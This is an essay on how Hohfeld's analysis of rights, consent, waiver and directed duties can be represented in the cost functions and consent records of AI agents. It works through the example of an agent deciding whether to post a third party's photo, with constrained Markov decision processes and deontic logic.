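# Consent, waivable rights and directed duties in the cost functions of AI agents

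## Rights owed to particular people, and how cost functions limit an AI agent

A directed duty is a duty owed to a particular person, who can often lift it by consenting. Suppose Ana wants her AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for her, to post an album online that includes a photo of Ben. Ana is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, so her wish is a good reason to post the album. But her wish doesn't settle whether the agent may post Ben's photo, because the claim against publishing it belongs to Ben, a third party who has given the agent no instructions and may not know that the agent exists. Once Ben consents, the agent may post the photo, which it previously had to leave out.

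Engineers often limit an agent with a cost function, which assigns a number to each state and action to track what the agent should avoid. Much of this practice comes from safe reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error under constraints. The things to avoid there are mostly physical, such as crashing or speeding, and a speed limit applies whether or not pedestrians agree with it. Publishing Ben's photo is different because Ben decides whether the agent should avoid it. Whether a cost function can express this depends on exactly what right Ben holds and how his consent changes it.

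Ben is claiming a right to privacy, and accounts of privacy differ on how far consent can permit access. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026) compare several in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*. They interpret the "right to be let alone", which the American lawyers Warren and Brandeis put forward in 1890, as a right that nobody have access to certain information in any circumstances. Under Alan Westin's account from the 1960s, people determine for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them, so the rule becomes no access without permission. Helen Nissenbaum adds context, because someone who discloses their HIV status on a dating app has not disclosed it to insurers. The album case follows Westin's account with Nissenbaum's refinement. Ben can let others see the photo, but agreeing to its use in an album for six friends does not permit its use on a public page.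 The law on photographs varies by country, so it is simplest to treat his claim as a moral one.

### Hohfeld's eight relations

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld thought that lawyers confused themselves by using the word "right" for several different things. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he considered formal definitions of the basic legal relations close to useless, so he arranged the relations in pairs and worked through cases. Each relation in his scheme holds between two parties and has a correlative, which is the same relation described from the other party's side. Philosophers have since applied the scheme to morality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the compact definitions that most of them use.

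A has a *claim* that B do something if and only if B has a *duty* to A to do it. Ben has a claim that the agent not publish his photo, and the agent has a duty to Ben not to publish it. These are two descriptions of one fact. In Hohfeld's own example a landowner has a right that a neighbour stay off the land, and the neighbour has a duty to the landowner to stay off. He suggested "claim" as the best synonym for "right" in this strict sense, and later writers say "claim-right". Ben, who has the claim-right, is the right-holder. (Whether software can owe anybody anything is open to dispute. Readers who doubt it can take "the agent's duty" as the duty of Ana and of the company that runs the agent, who act through it.)

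A has a *privilege* to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. Ana has a privilege, as far as Ben is concerned, to post pictures of her own breakfast, and Ben correspondingly has a *no-claim*, or in Hohfeld's wording a "no-right", that she refrain. Hohfeld imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling X to eat it if he can, while declining to promise that they will keep out of his way. X violates nobody's right by eating the salad, but an owner who grips the dish so tightly that X cannot eat violates no right of X's either. Ben's consent likewise frees the agent to post the picture, but it does not oblige Ben to send a sharper copy or to leave his name attached to it.

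Claims and privileges concern what people may do, while a *power* is the ability to change, by one's own act, who has which claims and privileges. Hohfeld observed that legal relations sometimes change through facts nobody controls and sometimes through facts under someone's voluntary control. In the second case, he gave the power to the person whose control is paramount. Ben has this power over the agent's duty not to publish the photo. The agent has the correlative *liability*, which here means exposure to a change, welcome or unwelcome. Hohfeld illustrated it with a Virginia statute that made certain men "liable" to serve as jurors. They had no duty to serve until a court took the necessary steps to impose one. Likewise, Ben can lift the agent's duty now by consenting, and can restore it by withdrawing his consent before the agent has posted the photo.

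A person can have a power without being free to use it. A landowner who has contracted with Y not to sell to Z can still sell to Z, and the sale takes effect, although it wrongs Y. Likewise, Ben may have promised his sister to keep pictures of himself off the internet. If he says yes to Ana's agent anyway, his consent still takes effect, and his sister's complaint is against Ben.

An *immunity* protects its holder from another party's power, and that party has the correlative *disability*. Ana has a disability here because she cannot remove Ben's claim. Hohfeld analysed agency as a principal's grant of powers to an agent, which exposes the principal to what the agent does with them. Ana can give the agent a great deal of authority over her own affairs, but she cannot give it a power she lacks, so her approval does not change the agent's duty to Ben. Of the eight relations, a disability is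 perhaps the easiest to overlook in a system that takes all its instructions from one person.

| Relation | Correlative | In the album case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | Ben has a claim that the agent not post his photo; the agent has a duty to Ben not to post it. |
| Privilege | No-claim | After Ben's yes the agent has a privilege, as regards Ben, to post it; Ben has no claim that it refrain. |
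| Power | Liability | Ben can lift the duty; the agent's position is open to change by him. |
| Immunity | Disability | Ben's claim is safe from Ana; Ana cannot lift the duty. |

Hohfeld also listed opposites, pairs of positions that one person cannot hold at the same time over the same matter. A claim excludes a no-claim, a privilege to do something excludes a duty not to do it, a power excludes a disability, and an immunity excludes a liability. The pair that matters for consent is privilege and duty. When Ben consents, he exercises a power that replaces the agent's duty to him with a privilege.

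Because each claim holds between two parties, Ben has many claims about his photo. Hohfeld called such rights "multital". Markovich and colleagues explain the term with an example from the legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds, in which a landowner has a claim that you stay off the land and identical claims against your mother, the landowner's employer and the Bishop of Ely. Similarly, Ben has separate claims against Ana's agent, Ana's cousin and every stranger with a copy of the file. If he consents to an act by Ana's agent, he ends only that agent's duty, and only for that act. The encyclopedia entry *The Scope of Consent* points out that a woman who lets one visitor into her house has not let anyone else in, and has not agreed to a kiss from that visitor either.

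Hohfeld also drew a distinction that is particularly relevant to software, between *operative* facts, which change a legal relation, and *evidential* facts, which only help to establish what the operative facts were. He pointed out that a signed contract has its operative effect on the day it is delivered, and that when a party later produces it in court, it is only evidence of what happened that day. Similarly, when Ben writes "go ahead", his sending of the message is operative. The copy in the agent's log a month later is evidence that he sent it, and a log can be incomplete, out of date or forged.

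### What consent changes, and how it differs from waiver and release

According to Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, when X validly consents to Y's doing something, X cancels a duty, based on X's claim-right, that Y owes to X not to do it. Philosophers still debate what makes consent valid; Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, lists being informed, free and competent among the conditions. Other things being equal, Y then has what Healey calls a directed permission, which means that Y will not wrong X by acting. Healey avoids Hohfeld's word "privilege" because people use it both for having no duty to X and for having no duty to anyone, and X's consent removes only the duty to X.

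Consent waives only the duties owed to the person who gives it. Suppose two surgeons agree to have sex with each other when they should be in the operating theatre saving a patient, Zack. Neither wrongs the other, since each has consented, but both wrong Zack. Similarly, if Y has promised Z not to eat X's salad, X's permission does not release Y from that promise. If the owner of a masterpiece lets somebody burn it, the burning may still breach a general duty to respect great art, which no particular person can waive. All three cases have counterparts in the album. For example, the friend who took the picture may have made Ana promise not to share it, and Ben's consent does not release Ana from that promise.

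Consent does not always remove every duty owed to the person who gave it. Healey describes a patient who agrees to either of two operations. A surgeon who believes that one is much better for the patient but performs the other wrongs the patient despite the consent, because the duty of care is separate from the duty not to cut without permission. Suppose that Ben tells the agent it may use either of two photos, and one shows his house number. If the agent owes Ben any care at all, it owes it to him to use the other photo. For a designer, this means that a cost function can include several costs for duties owed to the same person, and that person's consent may cancel one but not another.

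The literature does not distinguish firmly between consent and waiver. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, describes a friend who lends his car as temporarily waiving his right that the borrower not take it, and Tufts University's *Consent and Consent Theater* reports that some experts see the two as twins. Separating them is useful when writing rules. Consent is a right-holder's act that makes permissible, within a stated scope, something that would otherwise breach a duty to that person. Waiver is giving up a claim, or its enforcement, sometimes permanently. If Ben says "you can post this one", he consents to that post and keeps his claim over every other picture. If he says that nobody need ever ask him about photos again, he waives the claim itself. If he finds the picture already online and decides to let it go, he waives enforcement, but the agent still wronged him by posting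 it.

Waiver differs from forfeiture, which is the loss of a right through one's own wrongdoing or, as Tufts University notes, through failing to assert it in time. Unless some rule sets a deadline, Ben neither waives nor forfeits his claim by failing to answer a message.

Release from a promise resembles consent closely enough that some philosophers model one on the other. Dougherty argued in earlier work that consent is the counterpart of promising, since a promise turns a permission into a duty and consent turns a duty into a permission. He concluded that if release from a promise needs communication, consent does too. Renzo replies that Dougherty assumes what he needs to prove. Many people think a promise binds only once the other person accepts it, while consent needs no acceptance, so the two powers may differ in other ways too. For the album, the source of the duty matters. Ben has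 a privacy claim even though nobody promised him anything. If Ana had also promised him last summer that the picture would stay off the internet, there would be two duties, and Ben could lift the first by consenting and the second by releasing Ana. In ordinary conversation a single "go ahead" would usually do both, and an agent that records the two duties separately would need to know this.

### Infringing a right and violating it

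People are sometimes right to act against someone's claim. In the usage that follows Judith Thomson, whose work on rights runs from the 1970s to *The Realm of Rights* (1990), to infringe a right is to act against a claim that still stands, and to violate it is to do so wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who is starving and eats a pie that its owner has left to cool on a window sill. John does nothing wrong on balance, but he should still apologize, and pay for the pie if he can. This is hard to explain unless the owner's claim still stood when John ate the pie.

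Suppose the background of Ben's photo shows the number plate of a car that has just hit a cyclist and driven off. Nobody can reach Ben, and the police want the picture made public within the hour. If publishing it is justified, the agent infringes Ben's claim without violating it, and somebody owes Ben an explanation afterwards. The number of people who would benefit does not settle whether an infringement is justified. In Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), a sheriff can stop a lynch mob from hanging five people only by framing one person for murder, and Thomson reports that most people think he may not. Robert Nozick used the term "side constraints" for limits of this sort, which hold even when crossing them would reduce infringements overall.

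Specificationists instead build the exceptions into the right, so that the pie owner never had a claim against a starving man. As Shafer-Landau describes this view, whenever it was permissible to enter someone's property without permission, we can infer that the owner's right contained an exception for that case. Thomson and Joel Feinberg objected that nobody could ever list all the exceptions, that we could then use rights only to state the verdict in a dispute and never to help reach it, and that the view doesn't explain why an apology is owed. Specificationists have replied, and the debate continues.

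A designer can take Thomson's side on practical grounds even if the philosophical debate is unsettled. If the agent keeps counting the cost of publishing Ben's photo when something weightier overrides it, the agent can use that cost to work out that it owes Ben a message. It couldn't do this if the cost dropped to zero whenever publication was justified.

When Ben has fully consented to an act, and the act stays inside the scope he set, it infringes nothing because he has no claim against it at the time. Nobody owes him an apology, and there is no claim for a justification to outweigh. The act's cost to Ben's claim should therefore be zero. A small cost that Ana's pleasure in the album easily exceeds would usually produce the same behaviour, but it would treat Ben's claim as outweighed when he has waived it.

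### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of an agent that acts step by step. Ashton (2020) starts from this model in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, a study of how training might keep programs within the law. An MDP consists of a set of states S, a distribution over starting states, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. At each step t, the agent is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives the reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The next state is s′ with probability T(sₜ, aₜ, s′).

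"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, so the present state must include any information about the past that matters. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. In a task that ends after a fixed number of steps, such as posting an album, it can be set to 1 and left out. A policy π is a rule, often probabilistic, for choosing actions. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

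A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds cost functions c₁, c₂ and so on, up to some number k, each with its own limit, the cost budget dᵢ. The problem becomes:

choose π to maximize E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σₜ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to k.

E is the average over all the ways events could go while the agent follows π, and Σₜ is the sum over steps. Reward and costs are counted separately, so no amount of reward makes up for going over a budget.

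| Symbol | In the album case |
|---|---|
| State s | Which photos are in the album, who appears in them, who can see Ana's page, what the agent has posted so far |
| Action a | Post the whole album, post it without Ben's photo, send Ben a question, wait |
| Transition T | The chance that a question to Ben brings a yes, a no or silence by tomorrow |
| Reward r | How well the result serves Ana: say 10 for the whole album, 7 without Ben's photo, 0 for no album |
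| Cost c₁ | 1 when the agent publishes Ben's photo, otherwise 0 |
| Budget d₁ | The largest expected total of c₁ that the designer will accept |

Further costs could cover other people in the album, or money. If we ignore, for now, the option of asking Ben, a budget of d₁ = 0 means the agent never publishes his photo, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is practically always zero. Ana then gets 7. With d₁ = 0.05, the best policy publishes the whole album, including Ben's photo, one time in twenty, for an average reward of 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 7 = 7.15. The constraint allows this because it limits the average cost.

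### A fixed function and a changeable permission

The designer of a CMDP usually fixes every cost function before the agent starts work. Here, Ben changes the permission at run time, and he is the person the cost is meant to protect.

No constant cost can respect both Ben's claim against publication and his power to waive it. If publishing the photo costs 1 whatever Ben says, and the budget is 0, the agent leaves the photo out when he refuses, as it should, but also when he agrees. His agreement then changes nothing, and Ana needlessly loses 3 units of reward. Any other positive cost has the same result, because it also exceeds the budget. If publishing costs 0, the agent posts the photo even when Ben refuses, so his claim has no effect.

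Ashton met a similar difficulty with laws that depend on a sequence of past actions. He observed that a designer can add a variable to the state that records whether the sequence has occurred, though many such laws would make the state very large. A designer could likewise record Ben's answers in the state and make the cost depend on them. The cost function would then stay fixed while its value changed with his answers.

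Logicians who formalize Hohfeld have reached much the same view. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, separate Hohfeld's static relations, which determine what people may or must do, from the dynamic ones, which concern changing those relations. They approximate a power with the formula ◇[a]Xφ, which means it is possible (◇) that a sees to it ([a]) that at the next moment (X) φ holds. For Ben, φ would be "the agent has no duty to keep the photo offline". In their system, no action can change what people ought to do at the moment it is taken, so a change of duty always comes one step later. A CMDP that keeps Ben's answers in its state works the same way. The cost of posting is already fixed in state sₜ, so when Ben says yes, the cost changes in sₜ₊₁.

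Rong and Ding concede a weakness in their formula. The sign ◇ expresses what somebody can physically bring about, but Hohfeld had insisted that a legal power is something else. The CMDP has the same problem. Suppose Ben has not replied and Ana types "Ben won't mind". The transition function treats her message and a yes from Ben as the same kind of event, each leading to some new state with some probability. The definition of a CMDP doesn't distinguish Ben's exercise of a power from an attempt by Ana, who has no such power.

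## Making the cost depend on whose right it is and what that person has allowed

If the state records Ben's answers, Ana's "Ben won't mind" must not count as one of them. So a designer needs to write down who holds each right before deciding what the state should record.

### From a list of duties to a cost function

Each line of the list names a duty's holder, its bearer, the action that would breach it and the resource that the action uses or affects. For Ana's album it might begin like this:

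| Holder | Bearer | Action | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ana's agent | Publish | The photo of Ben |
| Ben | Ana's agent | Publish | Ben's surname, as a caption |
| The friend who took the photo | Ana, who promised not to share it | Share | The photo of Ben |
| Ana | Ana's agent | Spend | Ana's money, on extra storage |

The bearer has a column because Ben's permission to Ana's agent does not change her cousin's duty. The last two columns prevent permission for the photo from also covering the caption. Oversights at this stage are hard to repair later. For example, if nobody thinks of the friend who took the picture, no cost will protect her claim.

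Each holder then gets a separate cost. Suppose Carla is in the album too, and the designer adds her cost to Ben's under a single budget of 0.1. Carla has agreed to everything, so she uses none of the budget, and the agent may post Ben's photo without permission one time in ten. Separate budgets of 0.05 would prevent Carla's consent from making room for more breaches of Ben's claim. If every budget is zero, the two designs allow the same actions, but separate costs still show whose claim the agent acted against if something goes wrong. Ben can allow the photo and refuse the caption, so his own cost should also be split in two.

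The next step is to add a *consent state*, the part of the agent's state that records what each holder has allowed, refused or withdrawn. In the simplest version, Ben's entry, x_Ben, is "not asked", "yes", "no" or "withdrawn". *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a fuller record for robots. It lists the person consenting, the kinds of action they authorize, the places and time window in which these may happen, any exclusions, and whether the robot may pass the consent on to another machine, which is "no" unless the person says otherwise. For a photo, the audience would replace the place. Ben's entry might then allow posting on Ana's page, which six friends can see, until the end of June, without his surname and without passing the consent on.

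An update rule determines which events change the record, and this is where the designer can supply the distinction that the definition of a CMDP lacks. Only something Ben does may change x_Ben. When Ana types "Ben won't mind", the entry stays at "not asked". In Hohfeld's terms, the update rule gives Ben a power over the agent's duty and gives Ana a disability. (It doesn't establish that a message really came from Ben, or that his yes was valid.)

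The cost function can now be written in one line:

c_Ben(s, x, a) = 1 if action a would breach a duty to Ben that x_Ben does not lift, and 0 otherwise.

If Ben has not been asked, posting the photo has a cost of 1, the same as if he had refused. His consent lowers the cost to 0, and withdrawing it before the agent posts returns the cost to 1. If Ben agreed to have the photo online only for as long as he was happy with it, the list of actions must also include "leave the photo up" as a separate action. Otherwise, withdrawing consent after the photo is posted has no effect, because the agent has no remaining action that could incur a cost.

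### The album in numbers

Suppose the whole album is worth 10 to Ana and the album without Ben's photo is worth 6, rather than the 7 used earlier, so that Ben's answer makes more difference. Asking him causes a delay, which reduces the album's value to her by 1. He says yes with probability 0.6. The budget for c_Ben is zero, though how strict the limit should be is a separate choice.

Under a constant cost of 1, the agent always leaves the photo out and gets a total of 6. Asking Ben would only lower the total to 5.

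With the consent state in place, we can work backwards from Ben's answer. After a yes the agent can post the whole album for 10, and after a no it posts the album without him for 6. Asking is therefore worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 − 1 = 7.4,

which beats the 6 it would get by leaving the photo out without asking. The expected cost to Ben is still zero, since the agent posts his photo only if he has agreed. Ana gains 1.4 on average, and Ben's refusal has as much force as before.

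If Ben says yes with probability p, asking is worth 5 + 4p, which exceeds 6 when p is above one quarter. Below that, the agent drops the photo without asking him. This cost function therefore makes asking worthwhile only when a yes is likely enough, given what the photo is worth to Ana, and does not oblige the agent to ask. Because a yes is worth 4 more than a no, the agent also has an incentive to get a yes, which does no harm in this example only because the agent cannot influence the 0.6 probability of a yes.

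### Which consent rules a state can hold

People attach conditions to their consent. Ben might say "yes, for thirty days", "yes, once Carla has agreed" or "three pictures at most". Each condition makes the permission depend on past events. Ashton's idea of adding a variable to the state works for all such conditions, provided the record they require is finite.

Let m be the record, with finitely many possible values, and let u be the rule that updates it after each step, so that m′ = u(m, s, a, s′). Suppose that m and s together determine whether an action is permitted. The pair (s, m) can then serve as the state. From (s, m), action a leads to (s′, m′) with the old probability T(s, a, s′) if m′ = u(m, s, a, s′), and with probability 0 otherwise. The probability of each next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so the new process is Markov. The cost is 0 if the action is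 permitted in (s, m) and 1 if it isn't. Ben's thirty days need a counter from 0 to 30, his limit of three pictures needs a counter from 0 to 3, and the condition about Carla needs one bit.

The number of states grows quickly, as Ashton warned. With four possible values for each of ten people, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million, even without time limits. An agent can easily store ten entries, but planning for every combination separately will be difficult. Some rules also need a count with no upper bound, such as "Never have more pictures of me up than I've ever posted of you" in a friendship with no end date.

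An experiment in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) shows the effect of leaving out the record. A simulated drone carries biohazardous material across a small, windy grid to a hospital. It should stay away from a children's playground, but it may fly over the playground if it first visits a checkpoint where somebody inspects its cargo. A policy of avoiding the playground had an expected utility of just under 120, compared with less than 40 for a policy of visiting the checkpoint. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain in a footnote that the drone's policy could not change after the visit. If it could, the drone would take the faster route from then on, and the checkpoint policy would be the better one. Like Ben's yes, the inspection makes a better route permissible, but the drone could not use the permission because its state lacked the one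 extra bit needed to record the inspection.

The difficulty lies in what the record leaves out, not in the mathematical form. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) argues that adding a "constraint state" to what an agent observes is not enough if the delegation behind it is stale, the agent's tool use is not logged, or sensitive material moves through internal channels. Ana's agent faces simpler versions of this problem. If Ben said yes to Ana over the phone, x_Ben still reads "not asked" and the agent is stricter than necessary. If he withdrew his consent in a message to Ana's private account, x_Ben still reads "yes", and the agent will wrong him and record a cost of zero.

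### The consent model of Apeiron and colleagues

The most detailed account of how much the record should contain comes from research on multi-agent systems, which studies groups of people and programs that act on one another. Singh argued in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that to act responsibly, an agent has to accommodate the attitudes of its own users and, through other agents, the attitudes of those agents' users, and that understanding consent would help it do so. Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a formal model with algorithms in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*.

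They define consent as an action that removes the normative consequences of infringing a norm for a given purpose and under given conditions. The norm is one that protects somebody's "sovereignty" over their body, goods or knowledge. (In Thomson's terms, an act within the scope of consent infringes nothing, so they use "infringement" more loosely than she does.) On their view, consent involves both a mental act and a behavioural act, and only another behavioural act can change consent given through behaviour. In one of their examples, a parent lets a child take the car and then goes to sleep. The permission stands through the night, although the parent isn't thinking about it. A variable in the agent's state likewise keeps its value until some event changes it.

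The central object is a *consent instance*, which has five parts: the giver, the receiver, a set of agreed norms, the receiver's stated goal, and the action that needs consent. For the album these would be Ben, Ana's agent, the terms, "six friends see the album" and "post the photo". Normally the terms include at least one authorization and one commitment. An authorization permits the receiver to perform an action on one of the giver's resources while a condition c holds, where

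c = (start condition is true) and (expiry condition is false).

Ben's start condition might be that he has seen the final version of the picture, and his expiry condition that June has ended. Once the receiver has acted, a commitment binds it to bring about the stated goal. Apeiron and colleagues require a commitment so that the receiver must say what the consent is for, unless someone offers consent without being asked. The parties can add further terms, as when a person lends a car but forbids the borrower to park it outside a certain house.

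An instance is always in one of seven states. Negotiating and Active are stages along the way, and the other five are final.

| State | What has happened | In the album case |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The parties have not settled the terms | Ben wants to know who will see the picture |
| Deferred | They failed to agree | Ben insists on no caption, and the agent won't post without one |
| Active | They have agreed, and the terms are in force | Ben has said yes, and the agent has not posted yet |
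| Unrealised | The authorization expired before the receiver acted | June ends with the album unfinished |
| Renegotiate | One party withdrew | Ben changes his mind before the agent posts |
| Honoured | The receiver kept all the terms and achieved the goal | The six friends see the picture |
| Violated | The receiver broke at least one term | The agent posts before Ben has seen the final version |

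In a cost function, posting should have zero cost only while the instance is Active and the start condition holds. Once the instance is Honoured, posting the picture again needs fresh consent. "Violated" covers two different failures, and a designer would probably want to give each a separate cost. An agent that posts the picture too early has acted without authorization. If it posts on time but forgets to invite the six friends, it has done only what Ben authorized but has broken its commitment to him.

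The algorithm that monitors instances also needs a small fix before anyone bases costs on it. It checks for expiry, broken terms, fulfilled terms and withdrawal, in that order, and withdrawal does not count as expiry. If Ben withdraws, and the agent then posts the picture and achieves the goal before the next check, the algorithm marks the instance as Honoured because no agreed term has been broken. Making withdrawal an expiry condition would prevent this error.

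To find out whose consent an action needs, the agent runs a procedure that looks up the owner of the resource. If the agent is the owner, or already has the owner's authorization for this action, it needs nobody's consent. Otherwise the procedure returns the owner's name, and the agent opens a negotiation in which it must state a goal. The model allows the stated goal to differ from the real one so that it can represent insincere agents.

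Apeiron and colleagues apply this to Facebook's early Tag Suggestions feature, which suggested who was in users' photos. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the feature allegedly stored biometric data without consent, in violation of an Illinois law. In the model, Facebook initially may not scan a user's photo, store biometric data taken from it, or delete the user's account. The user then authorizes scanning from the time they upload the photo until they delete their account, and Facebook commits itself to suggesting a tag. The agreement doesn't mention storage, so storing the data remains prohibited and is the breach. Scanning and storing use the same photo, so the list of duties needs a column for the action as well as one for the resource.

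The story varies across nine use cases. In one, Facebook asks to scan the photo both to suggest tags and to collect biometric data, and the user agrees only to the tags. If Facebook accepts this, the instance becomes Active with the narrower goal. If it refuses, the instance becomes Deferred and Facebook may not scan the photo at all. In another, the user deletes the account before any scan, and the consent becomes Unrealised.

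The model assumes, for simplicity, that each resource has a single owner, which in the Facebook case is the user who uploads the photo. But Tag Suggestions was about recognizing the people in photos, many of whom were not the uploader, and the model does not account for them. Applied to the album, the look-up might well return Ana, who has the file, and the agent would never ask Ben. Apeiron and colleagues leave group ownership to future work. One way to handle it, using the list of duties, is to have the procedure return every holder who is owed a duty the action would breach and who has not yet consented, and to let the agent proceed only when nobody is left. For Ben's photo, it would return both Ben and the friend who took it.

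They also acknowledge that they have not built the model into a working system or studied how people use it. A later master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, implemented the model in simulations of resource sharing, with three agent personas and varying sensitivity to consent, and examined whether large language models can reason with it. Simulations can show how the rules interact, but it would take a study with people to find out whether Ben would put up with negotiating a start condition, an expiry condition and a commitment over one holiday picture.

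### Keeping the rules in a separate logical layer

A designer could also write consent rules in a deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions, instead of encoding them as numerical costs. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a module that does this, the Normative Supervisor. It translates the agent's situation and a set of norms into a logic in which exceptions can override conclusions, and a theorem prover works out what follows. For the album, the general rule would be "Do not publish a picture of someone", and the exception would be "unless that person has allowed it".

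Neufeld uses the module in two ways. In online compliance checking, it removes forbidden actions from the agent's options at each step, and if every option breaks some norm, it offers a lesser evil. In norm-guided reinforcement learning, it labels violations during training, and the agent learns from a second utility function that penalizes them. This second function is a cost function whose labels come from a theorem prover, so the logical and numerical approaches are more similar than they appear. In tests on simple computer games, both methods were effective but flawed, and they worked best together.

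A result from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas helps explain why a filter might need training alongside it. In randomly generated grid worlds, an agent was obliged to stay off squares with coins, even though the coins carried a reward. A "shield" blocked every move that would have broken the obligation. With certain initial guesses about the rewards, an agent that learned only from reward with the shield in place never learned to avoid the coins. Without the shield, its chance of meeting the obligation would have been below 0.2 on average. Likewise, if a filter only blocks an agent from including Ben's photo, the agent may never learn to leave it out.

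In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) build the logic into the learning procedure. The reward represents the agent's mission, and a formula represents the norm. One test formula requires a probability of at least 0.85 that a robot stays out of a hazard until it reaches its goal. The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula and then goes through the states in turn. For each action available in a state, it calculates the probability of satisfying the formula if the agent took that action and then followed its current policy. It discards the actions whose probability is below the threshold and picks the most rewarding of the rest.

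Without random exploration, this procedure provably ends at a policy that satisfies the formula and that no single permitted change would improve, though a better policy may exist. On a small grid with the hazard formula, even with the best exploration setting, the procedure found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs. If it misses the best policy in the album example, Ana gets a less valuable album, but Ben's claim is still protected.

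Ben's rule has to be "the photo stays offline until Ben consents or the album has gone up without it". In this logic, "A until B" is true only if B eventually happens. Ben consents with probability 0.6, so no policy could satisfy "the photo stays offline until Ben consents" with probability 1, even one that never posts anything.

Makarova and Abbas point out that their constraint is logical, whereas a CMDP's is numerical. For a simple prohibition, this is mostly a difference in notation. If the agent can breach Ben's claim at most once, and later costs count as much as earlier ones, then the expected total of c_Ben is exactly the probability of a breach, so "no breach with probability at least 0.95" and "a cost budget of 0.05" are the same limit. The logic is more useful when rules have exceptions, or exceptions to exceptions, because people can read the formula and check which rule removed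 an action. Makarova and Abbas also suspect that some obligations in their logic cannot be reproduced by any reward summed over single steps, and mention that tracking these obligations might take unbounded memory.

In some recent designs, learning cannot change the limits at all. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes hard constraints drawn from every party whose boundaries bind the agent. A "consent gate" and an "action firewall", which training cannot alter, enforce these constraints, and the constraints can change only through explicit approval. For Ben's claim, the approval would have to come from Ben, so the gate needs the same list of who holds which claim, and the same record of what each holder has said, as the cost function. If Ben's withdrawal never reaches the record, the photo will pass through both the gate and the firewall.

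### What a cost with Ben's name on it leaves out

Even if the record is complete, the agent would behave the same way if the designer renamed c_Ben "cost 7" and changed nothing else. This raises the question of how much of the duty *to Ben* the cost function represents.

De Kenessey (2024), in *Two concepts of directed obligation*, argues that "I owe it to you" can refer to two different relations. Under the *constraint relation*, your right gives me a reason not to do something. The reason concerns my own action and holds even if acting would make things better overall, though other reasons can outweigh it. You can usually waive the constraint. If I act against it, even justifiably, I owe you an explanation and compensation for any damage. Under the *accountability relation*, you can fittingly demand that I comply and resent me if I don't, and only you can forgive me.

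Constraint and accountability usually go together, which is why philosophers have tended to treat them as one. De Kenessey separates them with a case from Joel Feinberg. To stay alive in a blizzard, a hiker breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture. As with the starving man and the pie, the owner's right still stands, and the hiker has to explain and pay for the damage. The right also explains why a hiker who was merely uncomfortable would have had to stay out. Yet the owner could not fittingly have demanded over a walkie-talkie that the hiker freeze, and cannot fittingly resent the break-in now. Accountability depends on what the hiker should have done, which the constraint helps to determine.

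This also offers a way to settle the dispute over whether rights contain their own exceptions. On de Kenessey's view, Thomson and Feinberg are right that constraints apply even when a breach is justified, and the specificationists are right that accountability never extends to justified acts.

A cost function is an input too, so c_Ben can represent much of the constraint relation, provided it counts the agent's own act rather than the resulting harm. Posting Ben's photo without permission should cost 1 even if it makes him popular, just as the hiker still owes the cabin's owner an explanation if the hiker leaves everything spotless or the break-in brings a large insurance payout. The cost also has to depend on who posts the photo. If it applied whenever the photo was online, the agent might post it once to stop Ana's cousin from posting it twice.

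The cost function should treat conditions that Ben sets differently from emergencies. In another of de Kenessey's examples, a wife promises not to interrupt her husband's work unless their friend arrives. When the friend arrives, she has no reason not to interrupt and owes no apology for doing so, because the exception was part of the promise. If Ben says "only for Ana's birthday", then posting the photo for her birthday should have a cost of 0. He made no exception for a hit-and-run driver's number plate, so publishing the photo for that reason should still have a cost of 1.

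The cost c_Ben does not include the accountability relation. It equals 1 whether the agent published the photo to help the police or to please Ana, but Ben has grounds to resent only the second. The designer could not add accountability to the cost in advance, because accountability depends on how all the reasons balanced out. The agent would have to record it afterwards, along with whatever it now owes Ben.

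A further variable, z_Ben, can do this. Its values are "nothing owed", "explanation owed", "apology owed" and "settled". When the agent takes an action for which c_Ben is 1, z_Ben changes to "explanation owed" if the action was justified and "apology owed" if it wasn't. The two messages should differ, since De Kenessey suggests that the hiker should be sorry to have *had* to break in but shouldn't express regret for the choice itself. A new cost, c_repair, is 1 if a set deadline passes before z_Ben reaches "settled". If the budget for c_repair is zero, the agent has to contact Ben in time and, where necessary, take the photo down or make up for any damage.

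Deontic logicians call this pattern a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that arises when somebody breaches another duty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to place an order. In their drone world, the drone had a duty to reach the checkpoint with probability at least 0.7. They forced it off course towards the playground and verified that it then had a duty to return to the start, for a second attempt, with probability at least 0.6. The drone does not owe this correction to anyone in particular. A repair owed to Ben has to be made to Ben, so if the agent explains itself to Ana instead, z_Ben should not change.

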